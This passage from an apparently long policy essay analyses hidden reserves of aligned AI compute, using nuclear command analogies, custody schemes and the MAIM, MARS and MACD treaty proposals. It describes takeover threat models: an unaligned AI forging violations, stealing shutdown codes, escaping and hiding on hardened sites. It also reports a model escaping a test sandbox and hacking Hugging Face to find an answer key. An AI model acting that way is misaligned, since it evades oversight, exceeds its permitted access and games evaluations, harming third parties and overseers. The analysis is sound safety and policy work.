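| Second design | $50 million to adapt the software to other chips, shared among ten reserves | $5 million |
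| Staff | 15 people at $150,000 a year | $9 million |
| Electricity | 70% of capacity, at $100 per megawatt-hour | $2.5 million |
| Fuel | Tanks and diesel for 30 days | $1 million |
| Spare parts and secure communications | A round number | $5 million |
| **Total** | | **$82.5 million** |

The price of equipment affects the total most. If equipment cost $60 million per megawatt instead of $30 million, the reserve would cost about $143 million, while doubling the staff would raise the total only to $92 million. The budget assumes that an aligned model already exists and that its weights are free. It also leaves out anything the reserve would need to act, such as drones or control of machinery, which could easily cost more than the computers.

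Ten such reserves would cost $825 million, less than a tenth of the price of one Columbia-class submarine. To match the worked example, the owners would also need 90 empty sites that looked like the real ones. Each decoy would need a shell with cooling units ($5 million), heaters that used as much electricity as the computers would have ($2.5 million) and ten guards ($6 million), for a total of $13.5 million. All 90 would cost $1.2 billion, more than the ten real reserves combined.

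Decoys would also be a poor bargain. If the attacker can hit one more site with a $50,000 drone, each extra decoy costs 270 times as much as the drone needed to hit it. Even people with 99 times the AI's resources would run out of money first. Putting the reserves in ordinary buildings would be much cheaper, since a one-megawatt site can pass for a hospital or a supermarket. But an attacker that didn't care about casualties might hit real hospitals to be sure of destroying the reserves.

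The affordable version, at ten megawatts, is only about one part in 4,300 of the world total. At the same price per megawatt, a reserve with 1% of the world's AI computing would cost about $35 billion over four years, and its share would still shrink. If the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, the new computers in year two would have to be more than six times as powerful as the old ones for the same money to keep the share at 1%. If they were only twice as powerful, the share would fall to about 0.3%.

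## Who would control a hidden reserve?

People who have paid for a reserve must then decide who may order it to act and what should happen if nobody is left to give the order. Nuclear powers have argued about both questions since the 1950s.

### The always/never dilemma

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, explained the basic difficulty to a US Senate committee in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017). Nuclear weapons must always work when a country's leaders order their use, even after a devastating attack, but must never go off by accident or without a proper order. Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because measures that help meet one requirement can undermine the other. Giving more officers the power to launch makes it harder to disarm a country by killing its leaders, but also makes it more likely that a confused or disobedient officer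 will fire.

Coded locks called permissive action links help prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, because nobody can set off a locked weapon without the code. But Feaver thought that rules mattered more than equipment, and people more than rules. The more tightly commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to invent secret workarounds. If the keepers of an AI reserve found the unlocking procedure too slow, they might write the code on the wall.

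### Sealed letters and advance orders

Under the American rule, nobody may use a nuclear weapon without a message from the president or a successor. Holland (1988), a retired admiral, acknowledged that this makes the weapon ineffective if communications fail. For decades, though, American submarines had no coded locks on their missiles, so the rule depended on procedures and the crews. The Navy finished adding the locks in 1996 or 1997, according to secondary sources cited in NTI's *Summary of the 1992 Final Report of the Federal Advisory Committee* (2026).

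Britain still does without them. John Gower, a retired admiral who commanded two submarines, described the British system in *United Kingdom* (2019). Only the prime minister can order a launch, but each submarine has everything it needs to carry one out. Every new prime minister writes a letter to each submarine's commander, who may open it only after a long series of checks suggests that an attack has destroyed the government. According to Forces News, the letter is thought to give one of four instructions: retaliate, don't retaliate, use your own judgement, or join the American or Australian forces. Because only the prime minister knows which, an enemy can't count on escaping retaliation by killing the government, so a letter that forbids retaliation deters as well as one that orders it.

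The United States once went further and granted authority to retaliate in advance, which is called pre-delegation. President Dwight Eisenhower approved the instructions in late 1959, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). Between his presidency and Gerald Ford's, up to seven senior commanders could launch nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president in time, according to Feaver and Geers's *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*.

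Pre-delegation costs almost nothing compared with building communications that could survive any attack. The president can set its limits and take the authority back when contact returns. But a commander who can launch without Washington can also give an unauthorised order that looks genuine to everyone below. Some commanders also had their own views about when to fire. In 1957 General Curtis LeMay, who led the American bomber force, told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

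Advance orders can also be crude. One American plan called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China in certain circumstances if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against just one of the two countries, and limiting them to non-nuclear weapons if the attack was conventional. The United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of these authorities in 1976. The political scientist Arceneaux argues that states endanger stability when they delegate nuclear authority early in a crisis.

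### What Perimeter did

The Soviet Union kept launch authority highly centralised, which left it vulnerable to an attack on its leaders. Perimeter, the secret relay system, was one remedy. A command post would fire rockets that broadcast the launch order for 20 to 50 minutes as they flew over the missile fields. Missiles in silos could then launch without action by their crews.

According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a command center could order retaliation without hearing from the Soviet leader only if three conditions held:

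1. It had lost contact with the leader.
2. Sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The leader had given permission beforehand, probably early in the conflict.

The designers of Perimeter originally planned a more drastic version. Leaders could have switched it on at the first signs of an attack, and it would have sent the launch order automatically unless somebody stopped it in time. The Soviet Union rejected this version partly because people might have been unable to stop it.

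Accounts of what happened next conflict. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, quote a Soviet general who said that work on automatic triggers ended because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other officials said that the Soviet Union deployed an automatic version, for use only in crises. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, relies on Soviet documents, which suggest that the system never operated in automatic mode. The documents are probably better evidence than memories from years later, although Podvig warns that the record of Soviet nuclear incidents is incomplete.

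The Soviets also separated preparing to launch from launching. In peacetime their launch system physically could not carry out a launch order. A preliminary command from the leadership would connect it, and leaders could give that command on fairly weak evidence because it did not fire anything. They would then usually wait for nuclear explosions before ordering a launch. They could wait because they expected enough of their force to survive. Under the assumptions in one document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would be left after an attack, but these could still destroy 80 American targets.

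### Should an AI reserve wait for orders?

If a reserve may act only on human orders, an attacker can disable it by killing or isolating a few officials, or by impersonating them and ordering it to stand down. If it may act without them, it is a concealed AI with authority to use force, and a false alarm or a flaw in its values could start the war it was meant to prevent.

The three Soviet conditions fit AI badly, though they would be a reasonable starting point for a compromise. A nuclear explosion produces light, radiation and seismic waves that are hard to mistake for anything else, whereas an AI takeover might at first look like a software fault or a cut cable. Loss of contact is also weak evidence of a takeover when the reserve is already isolated. And leaders would give permission beforehand only if they saw a crisis coming, so the reserve might have no authority to respond to a surprise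 attack.

Human judgement has caught some mistakes. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, while the others recognised the order as an error. Thirty copies of the same AI, given the same information, would probably all have made the same choice. They might all have recognised the error, but if they had not, every command center would have gone on alert.

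The best-known case is less clear-cut. In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at a Soviet warning center, correctly judged that a report of several American missiles was false. He reasoned that a surprise attack was unlikely, that a real one would involve more missiles, and that the new satellites were unreliable. Podvig thinks popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war exaggerate the danger, because higher command centers would probably have recognised the false alarm anyway, and could at most have issued the preliminary command at that stage. If Podvig is right, the delay built into the system offered more protection than any one officer did.

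An AI reserve could copy that delay. It might be allowed to start its computers and check on other sites after a weak warning, but need much stronger evidence and a human order before attacking anyone else's machines. However, a submarine commander loses little by spending days on checks before opening a letter, while a reserve facing a fast-moving AI might not have days to spare.

### The case for automatic strikes

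Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought has suggested taking people out of one such decision. He made the argument in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought's July 2026 critique of the AI 2040 scenario. In that scenario, the United States and China enforce an AI treaty through mutually assured compute destruction, meaning each can destroy the other's data centers.

Davidson worried most that neither country would carry out the threat. A government that destroyed a cheating rival's data centers would expect to lose its own in return, and the cheater might already have copied its best models elsewhere. There might also be no time to deliberate. Using the scenario's figures, he estimated that if the deal broke down in 2033, the extra chips built under it would make a runaway improvement in AI about 25 times faster, so a process that would have taken a year could be over in two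 weeks. His "possible fix" was to program "highly reliable AI systems" to bomb data centers without human sign-off if they detected a violation.

An automatic system would have some advantages. Fear, lobbying by chip companies, or the killing of a president would not stop it. If both countries knew about it, neither could count on the other to hesitate. Its task would also be much narrower than a reserve's, because the treaty would define the violation and the targets would be known buildings.

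However, the strike would depend entirely on detecting violations correctly. Davidson himself thought high reliability would be very difficult to achieve against a cheater that could use millions of expert-level AIs to try to fool the inspectors. An unaligned AI could forge evidence to set off a catalytic war of the kind described earlier, and would then have little need for a first strike of its own. People might not be able to catch the mistake either. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people normally don't know how an AI reached its conclusions, so they can't be certain that it has assessed a situation correctly.

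Even rare errors add up. Suppose a system checks for violations every hour and wrongly reports one in every million checks. It would have about an 8% chance of launching a mistaken strike within ten years. If ten reserves each had such a system and the authority to act alone, the chance of at least one mistaken strike would be about 58%, assuming their errors were independent. A person who caught nine out of ten false alarms would cut the risk for a single system to just under 1%, but might also refuse to act on a real violation.

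Feaver told the Senate that engineers had for decades been able to remove people from the nuclear launch sequence, and that every generation of leaders had understood that doing so would be "foolhardy in the extreme". Those leaders did not have AI that could weigh evidence as well as an expert, so their judgement doesn't settle the question. But Davidson's proposal assumes that the AI is highly reliable, and nobody yet knows how to establish that for a system this powerful.

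### Could anyone know that the reserve is aligned?

Asking an AI whether it is aligned is not a reliable test, because an unaligned AI could lie. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the similar problem of AI with secret loyalties, which appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. They note that researchers have already trained AI systems to deceive users about the systems' intentions. That deception was basic and easy to discover, but more advanced AI could hide its loyalties much better.

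Auditors could still test the AI on a very wide range of inputs, study its internal activity and search its training data for signs of tampering. Davidson and colleagues worry that auditors might fail if their own AI is weaker than the developer's, or if the developer denies them access to the model's internals or training data.

The owners of a hidden reserve would have good reason not to let outsiders study the model, since anyone who did could reveal its weaknesses to an attacker. The reserve would also be hard to monitor once it was running, because it would have few staff on site and could not send its records to outside experts without creating a connection.

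A more awkward problem is that a reserve is most likely to be unaligned when people need it most. If an unaligned AI appeared because the usual training methods don't work, people probably used the same methods to train the reserve, so it may be unaligned too. The reserve is more likely to be aligned if the hostile AI came from one careless developer, or if somebody made it hostile on purpose.

Keeping a reserve aligned is partly easier than getting it aligned, because weights stored in a safe don't change. But a running system reads news, builds up notes and receives updates, any of which could change what it does. It could also keep following instructions that people no longer want, such as those of a government that has since lost an election.

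Doing without a reserve is risky too, so its owners don't need to be certain that it is safe. If a reserve would cut the chance of a catastrophic attack from 5% to 3%, it is worth having as long as its own chance of causing an equal catastrophe is below 2%. At present, nobody can estimate the risk from the reserve with any confidence.

### What if a few people hold it?

An AI can do exactly what its owners want and still be dangerous to everyone else. Davidson and colleagues focus mainly on how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey, but AI loyal to one leader could replace them. A company executive could also give AI systems secret loyalties, which those systems might pass on to the generations of AI they help build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI exceptionally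 good at hacking, planning and designing weapons.

A hidden reserve would provide that exclusive access by design. The secrecy that protects it from an enemy would also hide it from legislatures and courts. And if it could survive a superhuman attacker, it could also survive a new government's attempt to shut it down, which would give its holders something like a second-strike capability against their own country.

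In ordinary times, the ten-megawatt reserve priced earlier would have too little of the world's AI computing to overpower everyone else. It would be more dangerous if it controlled weapons, or after an attack that destroyed most other AI. Its keepers might then effectively be the government, without anyone having chosen them.

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing AI for secret loyalties, sharing access among independent groups and buying military AI from several suppliers. They also want a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Most of these measures would let more people know about the reserve, which makes a leak more likely.

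### Sharing custody

Owners can divide control of a hidden reserve among people who don't need to know where it is. Cryptographers can split a key among five people so that any three can reconstruct it, while any two learn nothing about it. The five might be the head of government, the leader of the opposition, a judge, a general and an official from an allied country.

The number of approvals required is a direct choice between "always" and "never". In this table, each holder has a 70% chance of being alive, reachable and willing to approve after a real attack, and a 1% chance per year of approving an attack wrongly. Both figures are made up.

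| Approvals needed | Chance that a justified order goes through | Chance of a wrongful order in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 4.9% |
| Any two | 97% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Any three | 84% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Any four | 53% | about 1 in 20 million |
| All five | 17% | 1 in 10 billion |

Two or three approvals look like a good compromise, but the table assumes that the holders make mistakes independently. An AI that could forge calls and documents might deceive all five with the same story. If the chance of that were 0.5% a year, the yearly risk of a wrongful order would be at least 0.5%, however many approvals the owners required.

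The lock would also have to withstand the AI it restrains. Unlike a nuclear warhead, an AI that is good at hacking could look for a way around its own software lock. A cable that somebody has to plug in by hand is cruder but probably safer.

Several independent reserves, held by different institutions or countries, would make it harder for one group to seize power, but they could also interfere with each other. Feaver and Geers warned that a country can end up with "multiple presidents" if command passes down a chain of officials while communications fail and recover. If two reserves lost contact, whoever controlled each one might conclude that theirs was the last one left, or that the other was the attacker.

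Letting cleared outsiders inspect such a system has a precedent. In 1992 a committee led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed the safeguards on American nuclear weapons. It heard from authorities outside government and took account of dissenting views. Much of its report is still secret, but NTI found compelling evidence that the Pentagon acted on the committee's advice about coded locks for submarines. Inspectors of an AI reserve could divide the work, because every copy of the weights is identical. One team could test the model and its training data at an ordinary laboratory, without knowing where the copies are kept. Another could visit the sites and check that each copy's cryptographic fingerprint matched that of the tested model.

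The owners could also limit what the reserve can do. If it can only help people rebuild, and has no weapons or outside connections, a false alarm will do little harm and a would-be dictator will find it less useful. But such a reserve would also do little to deter an attack.

Short of fully arming the reserve, its owners could give it more freedom to defend than to attack. According to the National Security Archive, American presidents similarly allowed almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers while trying to prevent impulsive use elsewhere. Feaver and Geers thought the case for delegating authority in advance was stronger for defensive weapons, which are useful only briefly and might do less harm if used wrongly. An AI reserve might disconnect itself, remove hostile code from its own machines and warn other sites without asking anyone. Attacking machines elsewhere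 would need approval from the keyholders or, if they were dead, from a crew at the site with sealed instructions like a British submarine commander's. That crew would need a way to learn about the outside world that did not depend on the AI asking for permission.

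## Would protecting AI capability steady a rivalry or unsettle it?

A hidden reserve may alarm its owners' rivals, even if the owners divide the keys carefully. Another government can't inspect the owners' intentions. It knows only that it could no longer stop their AI. Strategists disagree about whether this makes an attack more or less likely.

### The case for staying vulnerable

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wanted AI projects to remain easy to sabotage. They described a condition called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any country that tries to dominate the others through AI will have its project disabled by them, so no country has much reason to try. Supporters hope this would force countries to develop the most powerful AI on terms their rivals could accept. That would slow development, leave more time for alignment research and make it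 harder for one government or company to overpower the rest.

A project in a deep bunker, with copies at dozens of other sites, would escape the threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore argued against hardening data centers, which they thought would make escalation more likely. They preferred that data centers be built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and that rivals be able to see enough of what happens inside. They also wanted governments to state clearly in advance how far they would escalate.

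A made-up example shows how a bunker could provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival's new data center will let the rival dominate it, and it counts being dominated as a loss of 100. Attacking the site would bring a loss of 20 and have an 80% chance of ending the project for good. The rival is considering a bunker that would cut the attack's chance of success to 10%. The table shows what the government expects to lose.

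| State of the site | If it attacks now | If it waits to see whether the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, and will stay so | 30 | 20 |
| Unprotected, with a bunker under construction | 30 | 50 |
| Bunker finished | 65 | 50 |

The government attacks only while the bunker is under construction. If the site will stay unprotected, the government can wait, because it can still attack later. The result depends on how likely the government thinks domination is. If it put the chance below 25%, it would let the rival finish the bunker.

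### The case for making attacks expensive

Mutual AI Redundant Safeguards (MARS) is a 2025 proposal to do roughly the opposite of MAIM. Its author considers MAIM unrealistic because governments have not agreed on clear red lines or ways to monitor each other, and the United States is racing ahead. Countries that fear coming second will be tempted to attack whoever is first.

The proposed remedy applies a principle from computer security. No system is perfectly secure, but its owners can make breaking in take more effort than it is worth. Countries would harden their data centers and spread them widely, eventually beyond Earth. The author argues that bombing one would then achieve little, because a finished model may take up only a few terabytes and people could run it elsewhere. The file size is about right, but a backup does not replace the bombed chips. The author also designs mass-produced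 nuclear reactors, which scattered data centers would need.

The last row of the table supports MARS, since the government leaves the finished bunker alone. But the government also expects to lose 50 rather than 20, because it can no longer stop a rival that becomes dangerous. It would probably respond by speeding up its own AI projects. The MARS proposal also concedes that protected data centers may make a nuclear attack less likely but make losing control of a superintelligence more likely. It calls for ways to observe what the AI is doing, but leaves that problem mostly to others.

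The two proposals conflict less than they seem to. MARS might keep the peace once the bunkers exist, but countries would first have to avoid war during the years it takes to build them.

### Data centers within a rival's reach

In the AI 2040 scenario, the United States and China each build their new data centers where the other could destroy them, under a system called mutually assured compute destruction (MACD). Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called this a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). An important difference is that under MACD the two sides arrange their vulnerability by treaty.

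Under the deal that Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from China, and Chinese chips would need one from the United States. As a cruder backup in case somebody got around the codes, America would build data centers in Mongolia and China would build them in Canada. The blogger hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, quotes the scenario's reasoning that if the deal collapsed, American and Canadian forces would move in on China's data centers, and the Chinese would wreck their own chips rather than let them be captured. The same would happen in reverse in Mongolia.

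Kokotajlo wanted the destruction to cost a lot of money but kill almost no one. Firing missiles at data centers outside Washington could easily start a world war, but he hoped that destroying machines in Mongolia would be an "off-ramp" from one.

The treaty would hold back research into better algorithms but let countries keep building computing power. Some of that power would go to alignment research, and some would make up for safety methods that waste computing. But if the deal collapsed, countries would resume the race with far more chips than before. MACD is meant to remove those extra chips. Kokotajlo said it would therefore apply only to data centers built after the deal, returning everyone to roughly where they started. Davidson, in Forethought's critique of the scenario, calculated that the world's AI computing would grow about 100-fold by 2033, so MACD would still cover about 99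 of every 100 chips.

The scenario's authors preferred this arrangement to a separate plan for sabotage without a treaty. In that plan, the United States gathers its allies, merges the main American AI projects under the president and sabotages China's. The two countries move from cyberattacks to physical attacks, and by 2031 the president is under pressure either to hand control to AI or to risk war. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that one author put the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% with the treaty, 50% with sabotage and 25% with an all-out race, but had little confidence in the exact figures. Five authors put the chance of anything like the treaty happening at only 3% to 15%.

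### Who gains if the deal collapses?

Davidson adds that under the arrangement, countries also keep some computing in "cold storage", where MACD does not threaten it. Each country's share of this protected stock matches its share of the world's AI computing before the deal. Presumably this serves the purpose Kokotajlo described, leaving each country roughly as strong as it was at the start.

By 2040 those old shares are very different from the current ones.

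| | Share of computing in 2040, while the deal holds | Share of computing in cold storage |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 80% |
| China | 20% | 8% |
| Everyone else | 45% | 12% |

While the deal holds, China has a little over half as much computing as the United States. If both sides carry out their threats, only the cold storage is left, and China has a tenth as much as the United States. Davidson rounded these ratios to 1:2 and 1:10. The rest of the world would lose even more relative to the United States, going from more computing to less than a sixth as much.

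After a breakdown, protected stocks would determine which country had the advantage, regardless of each country's share of the exposed machines. This would be true even if the protected stocks were a tiny fraction of the total.

This weakens China's ability to deter the United States from cheating. China could punish cheating only by making its own relative position five times worse, and American leaders would know that. Equal reserves would create a different problem, because a breakdown would then move the ratio from 1:2 to 1:1. China would gain ground, and the United States might suspect it of wanting a breakdown. A breakdown would leave the ratio unchanged only if the protected stocks stood in the same ratio as the exposed ones, and the owners would have to keep adjusting the protected stocks as the exposed ones grew.

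The size of the reserves matters too, but Davidson gave only the shares. If the cold storage were as large as the world's stock at the start of 2029, about 200 million H100-equivalents in the scenario, the United States would have 160 million and China 16 million. Hamamoto reports that the world total in the scenario reaches 60 billion in 2034, so the cold storage would be about one three-hundredth of it.

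To restore the 1:2 ratio, China would need to hide another 64 million H100-equivalents, or roughly one in every 940 in the world in 2034. In the scenario's first year, each side is satisfied once it knows the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing. A 1% error in 2034 would be 600 million H100-equivalents, three times the cold storage. Inspectors watching the factories would probably count new chips more accurately than old ones. But a treaty that made reserves so decisive would need much more precise inspection than one meant only to prevent secret training runs.

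Chips that a country hid before the deal would matter less. The AI Futures Project's upper estimate for a competent Chinese diversion was 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If the deal broke down, that would improve China's ratio only from 1:10 to about 1:8.5.

Reserves that returned every country to its old position would preserve most of the danger that the deal was supposed to postpone. The AI Futures Project wrote that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted, so the computing power of 2029 was already nearly enough to build it. Countries that took the same amount out of cold storage would also have better algorithms to run on it, developed in the years since.

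### Davidson's objections to MACD

Davidson compared the growing stock of chips to "dry tinder". He estimated that by 2040, a runaway improvement in AI that would once have taken a year could take a day. Companies would also have published algorithms that the treaty banned as too dangerous, and a cheater could switch to all of them at once.

At that speed, if inspectors needed several days to detect cheating, the cheater might already have superintelligence. Kokotajlo proposed speeding up detection by having companies publish logs of their research as it happened, so rivals and outside experts could raise the alarm without waiting for a monthly inspection. This would work well against a careless company, but less well against a government that had tampered with the logs.

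Destruction might also be slow. A cheater could prepare to disrupt the other side's forces, fly in troops to defend its data centers and secretly disable the shutdown codes. Davidson suggested keeping each country's armed forces well away from its own data centers. He also pointed out that a third power could cause problems. If Europe caught up, it would presumably have some data centers within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European project, and China and Europe might cheat together.

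Davidson's greatest worry was that neither side would carry out its threat. Under MACD, the fear of retaliation that discourages a nuclear attack would discourage the other side from punishing a cheater. The punishment would also have to include destroying chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, because the cheater could otherwise rebuild quickly. Nvidia had already lobbied successfully against American limits on selling its chips, and Davidson expected far stronger pressure against destroying them.

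Kokotajlo accepted that the losses would be enormous and thought they should be, so that countries would use MACD only to stop something even worse and would settle ordinary disputes with tariffs and diplomacy. He also accepted that a confident American government might call everyone's bluff. If a company had a plausible argument that its superintelligence would be safe, other countries might decide that the danger didn't justify wrecking their economies. He still thought this was better than the present situation, because the company would have had to convince the rest of the world first.

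That reply assumes governments can judge the danger correctly. Kokotajlo called mistakes by regulators his greatest concern. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of the scenario, argues that radar can detect a missile launch but nobody has an equally clear signal that AI research has become dangerous, so governments would have to act on the opinions of experts who disagree. The critic also thought the proposal gave governments no procedure for settling a dispute before they used the switch, and asked whether the plan was to have a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The scenario's team replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and that even a loose arrangement would be better than none.

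The same critic worried that China might use MACD deliberately, because its economy depends less on advanced chips than America's does. This worry is compatible with Davidson's 1:10 ratio because the two apply to different contests. China might gain from destroying everyone's chips if the next contest were over industrial production, but the United States would have most of the remaining computers in another race to superintelligence. A government considering a breach would have to guess which kind of contest would follow.

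Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubted that deliberate vulnerability would produce stability, because Canada and Mongolia would have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty, access to technology and security guarantees. Kokotajlo saw some of this as an advantage, because hosting the data centers would give a country like Mongolia some power over AI. Hosting them would also give the country's government, or anyone who overthrew it, a chance to seize much of a superpower's computing power.

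According to hardlyworking1, Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, thought his plan to build many more data centers was wise only if secret projects were a serious concern and both inspection and MACD were reliable. Davidson accepts much of the plan's reasoning but doubts that inspection and MACD would be reliable. He leans towards stopping the growth of computing while allowing slow improvement in software, so that less computing power would be available if the arrangement broke down. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but preferred to hold back new kinds of AI, which he thought more likely to break existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones.

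Davidson's alternative would make a reserve much easier to maintain. If nobody builds more chips, a reserve keeps its share of the world's computing power, except for chips that break down, and its owners only need to copy in better models. Without an enormous new supply of chips, either side would also gain less by hiding a small fraction of the total.

### One machine with three roles

Nuclear powers try to protect their weapons and leave their cities exposed. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting defences against long-range missiles, partly because a country that could shield its cities might feel free to attack. Hidden submarines were more reassuring because they made it harder for either side to win by striking first.

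Nobody can divide AI this way, because the same chips serve as the weapon, a growing part of the economy and the source of the danger. A government that protects its computing in order to retaliate also protects its ability to win the race. MAIM's supporters focus mainly on that race, while the case for MARS mainly concerns computing as a target that invites attack.

Unlike a missile hidden on a submarine, a hidden computing cluster can also become more capable over time. Its owner might use it for a year to train a model that gives them a decisive lead. A rival could not tell from outside whether the cluster was meant for retaliation or for a surprise victory.

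Countries might partly separate the two uses by building reserves that are good at running finished models but bad at training new ones. Many small sites with slow connections would do this, since spreading a large training run across them roughly triples its cost. In the AI 2040 scenario, both sides also fit each other's data centers with devices that show whether anyone is training a new model. A reserve with such a device would look less threatening.

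One difficulty is that inspectors would have to know where the reserve was, which would undo much of the protection. Another is that a model could help build a successor without training it, since thousands of copies working as researchers could design better algorithms for somebody else to use in training.

How large a reserve rivals could tolerate depends on how quickly AI can improve with limited computing. Astral Codex Ten reported the AI Futures Project's calculation that a secret project with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors couldn't find would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion (a rapid cycle in which AI builds better AI). A reserve of that size would give its owner a poor chance of winning a race against everyone else's data centers, but a much better chance if MACD had just destroyed them.

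### If the rival is an unaligned AI

MAIM and MACD both require a rival with known data centers that it doesn't want to lose. An unaligned AI might fit that description at first, while it was still running on its developer's machines. A foreign government able to destroy those machines could then protect everyone, including the country that built them. In that case, burying the data center under a mountain would make everyone less safe.

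MACD could help an unaligned AI once it had escaped. By forging a treaty violation, the AI could get the two governments to destroy each other's computing, and most of the aligned AI with it. According to Kokotajlo, roughly 1% of the computing useful for AI progress in 2029, or about 2 million H100-equivalents, would be outside large data centers. An unaligned AI that held that much in 2034 would have one part in 30,000 of the world's computing. If MACD then destroyed all other computing except 200 million H100-equivalents in cold storage, the AI's share would jump to about 1%.

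That is the 99-to-1 world Christiano imagined, and people would reach it only because the cold storage had survived. Without it, the AI could have nearly all of the remaining computing. A reserve that might upset the balance between two states could therefore save both of them from the AI.

The shutdown codes would create a similar weakness. They would let one government switch off another's chips without bloodshed, so an AI that stole or blocked the codes could do the same. It would not need to find each data center, because the treaty would have connected them all to the same kind of switch. People could leave such switches out of the reserve, but then they would have no quick way to stop the AI inside it if it turned against them.

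Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 3% chance that the reserve's own AI will turn on its owners and a 5% chance that an unaligned AI outside will attack. A remote switch would stop a hostile reserve nine times out of ten, but would also give the outside attacker a 50% chance of disabling a loyal reserve. If the owners consider the two failures equally bad, the switch removes 2.7 percentage points of risk and adds 2.5, so it hardly matters whether they install it. An on-site manual lever might give the attacker only a 10% chance, which would add 0.5 points. The lever would be the better choice if it stopped a hostile reserve at least half as often as the remote switch did, but the crew would have to stay alive and recognise the problem.

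An unaligned AI can also hide and disperse, and it may benefit from defenses people build for themselves. Kokotajlo described an incident in which an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of a test environment and hack another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. The model was trying to pass a test, so the incident is weak evidence that an AI would try to take over, but it does show that an AI can reach machines belonging to people who had no part in running it. If an unaligned AI copied itself onto a network of hardened sites with their own power, spare parts and automatic repairs, the copy would be as well protected as the aligned AI there.

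Some measures favour the defenders more than others do. An escaped AI could run on a large network of idle chips, but not on a drive of weights stored in a safe. A copy could also stay unnoticed more easily at a site designed to run for months without people than at one with guards and inspectors.

Limiting the speed of a reserve's connections could also help. Astral Codex Ten describes data centers whose links are so slow that an AI would need decades to send out its own weights. At 20 kilobits a second, sending out a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 20 years. A thousand words would still get through in under three seconds, so the reserve could receive news and give advice. The slow link would also make it harder for an outside AI to copy itself in.

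The same limit would stop an aligned reserve from spreading quickly to clean machines after an attack. Its keepers could store drives at other sites in advance and carry them to the new machines by hand. People would still decide whether the reserve spreads, but an unaligned AI outside would be copying itself faster over ordinary networks.
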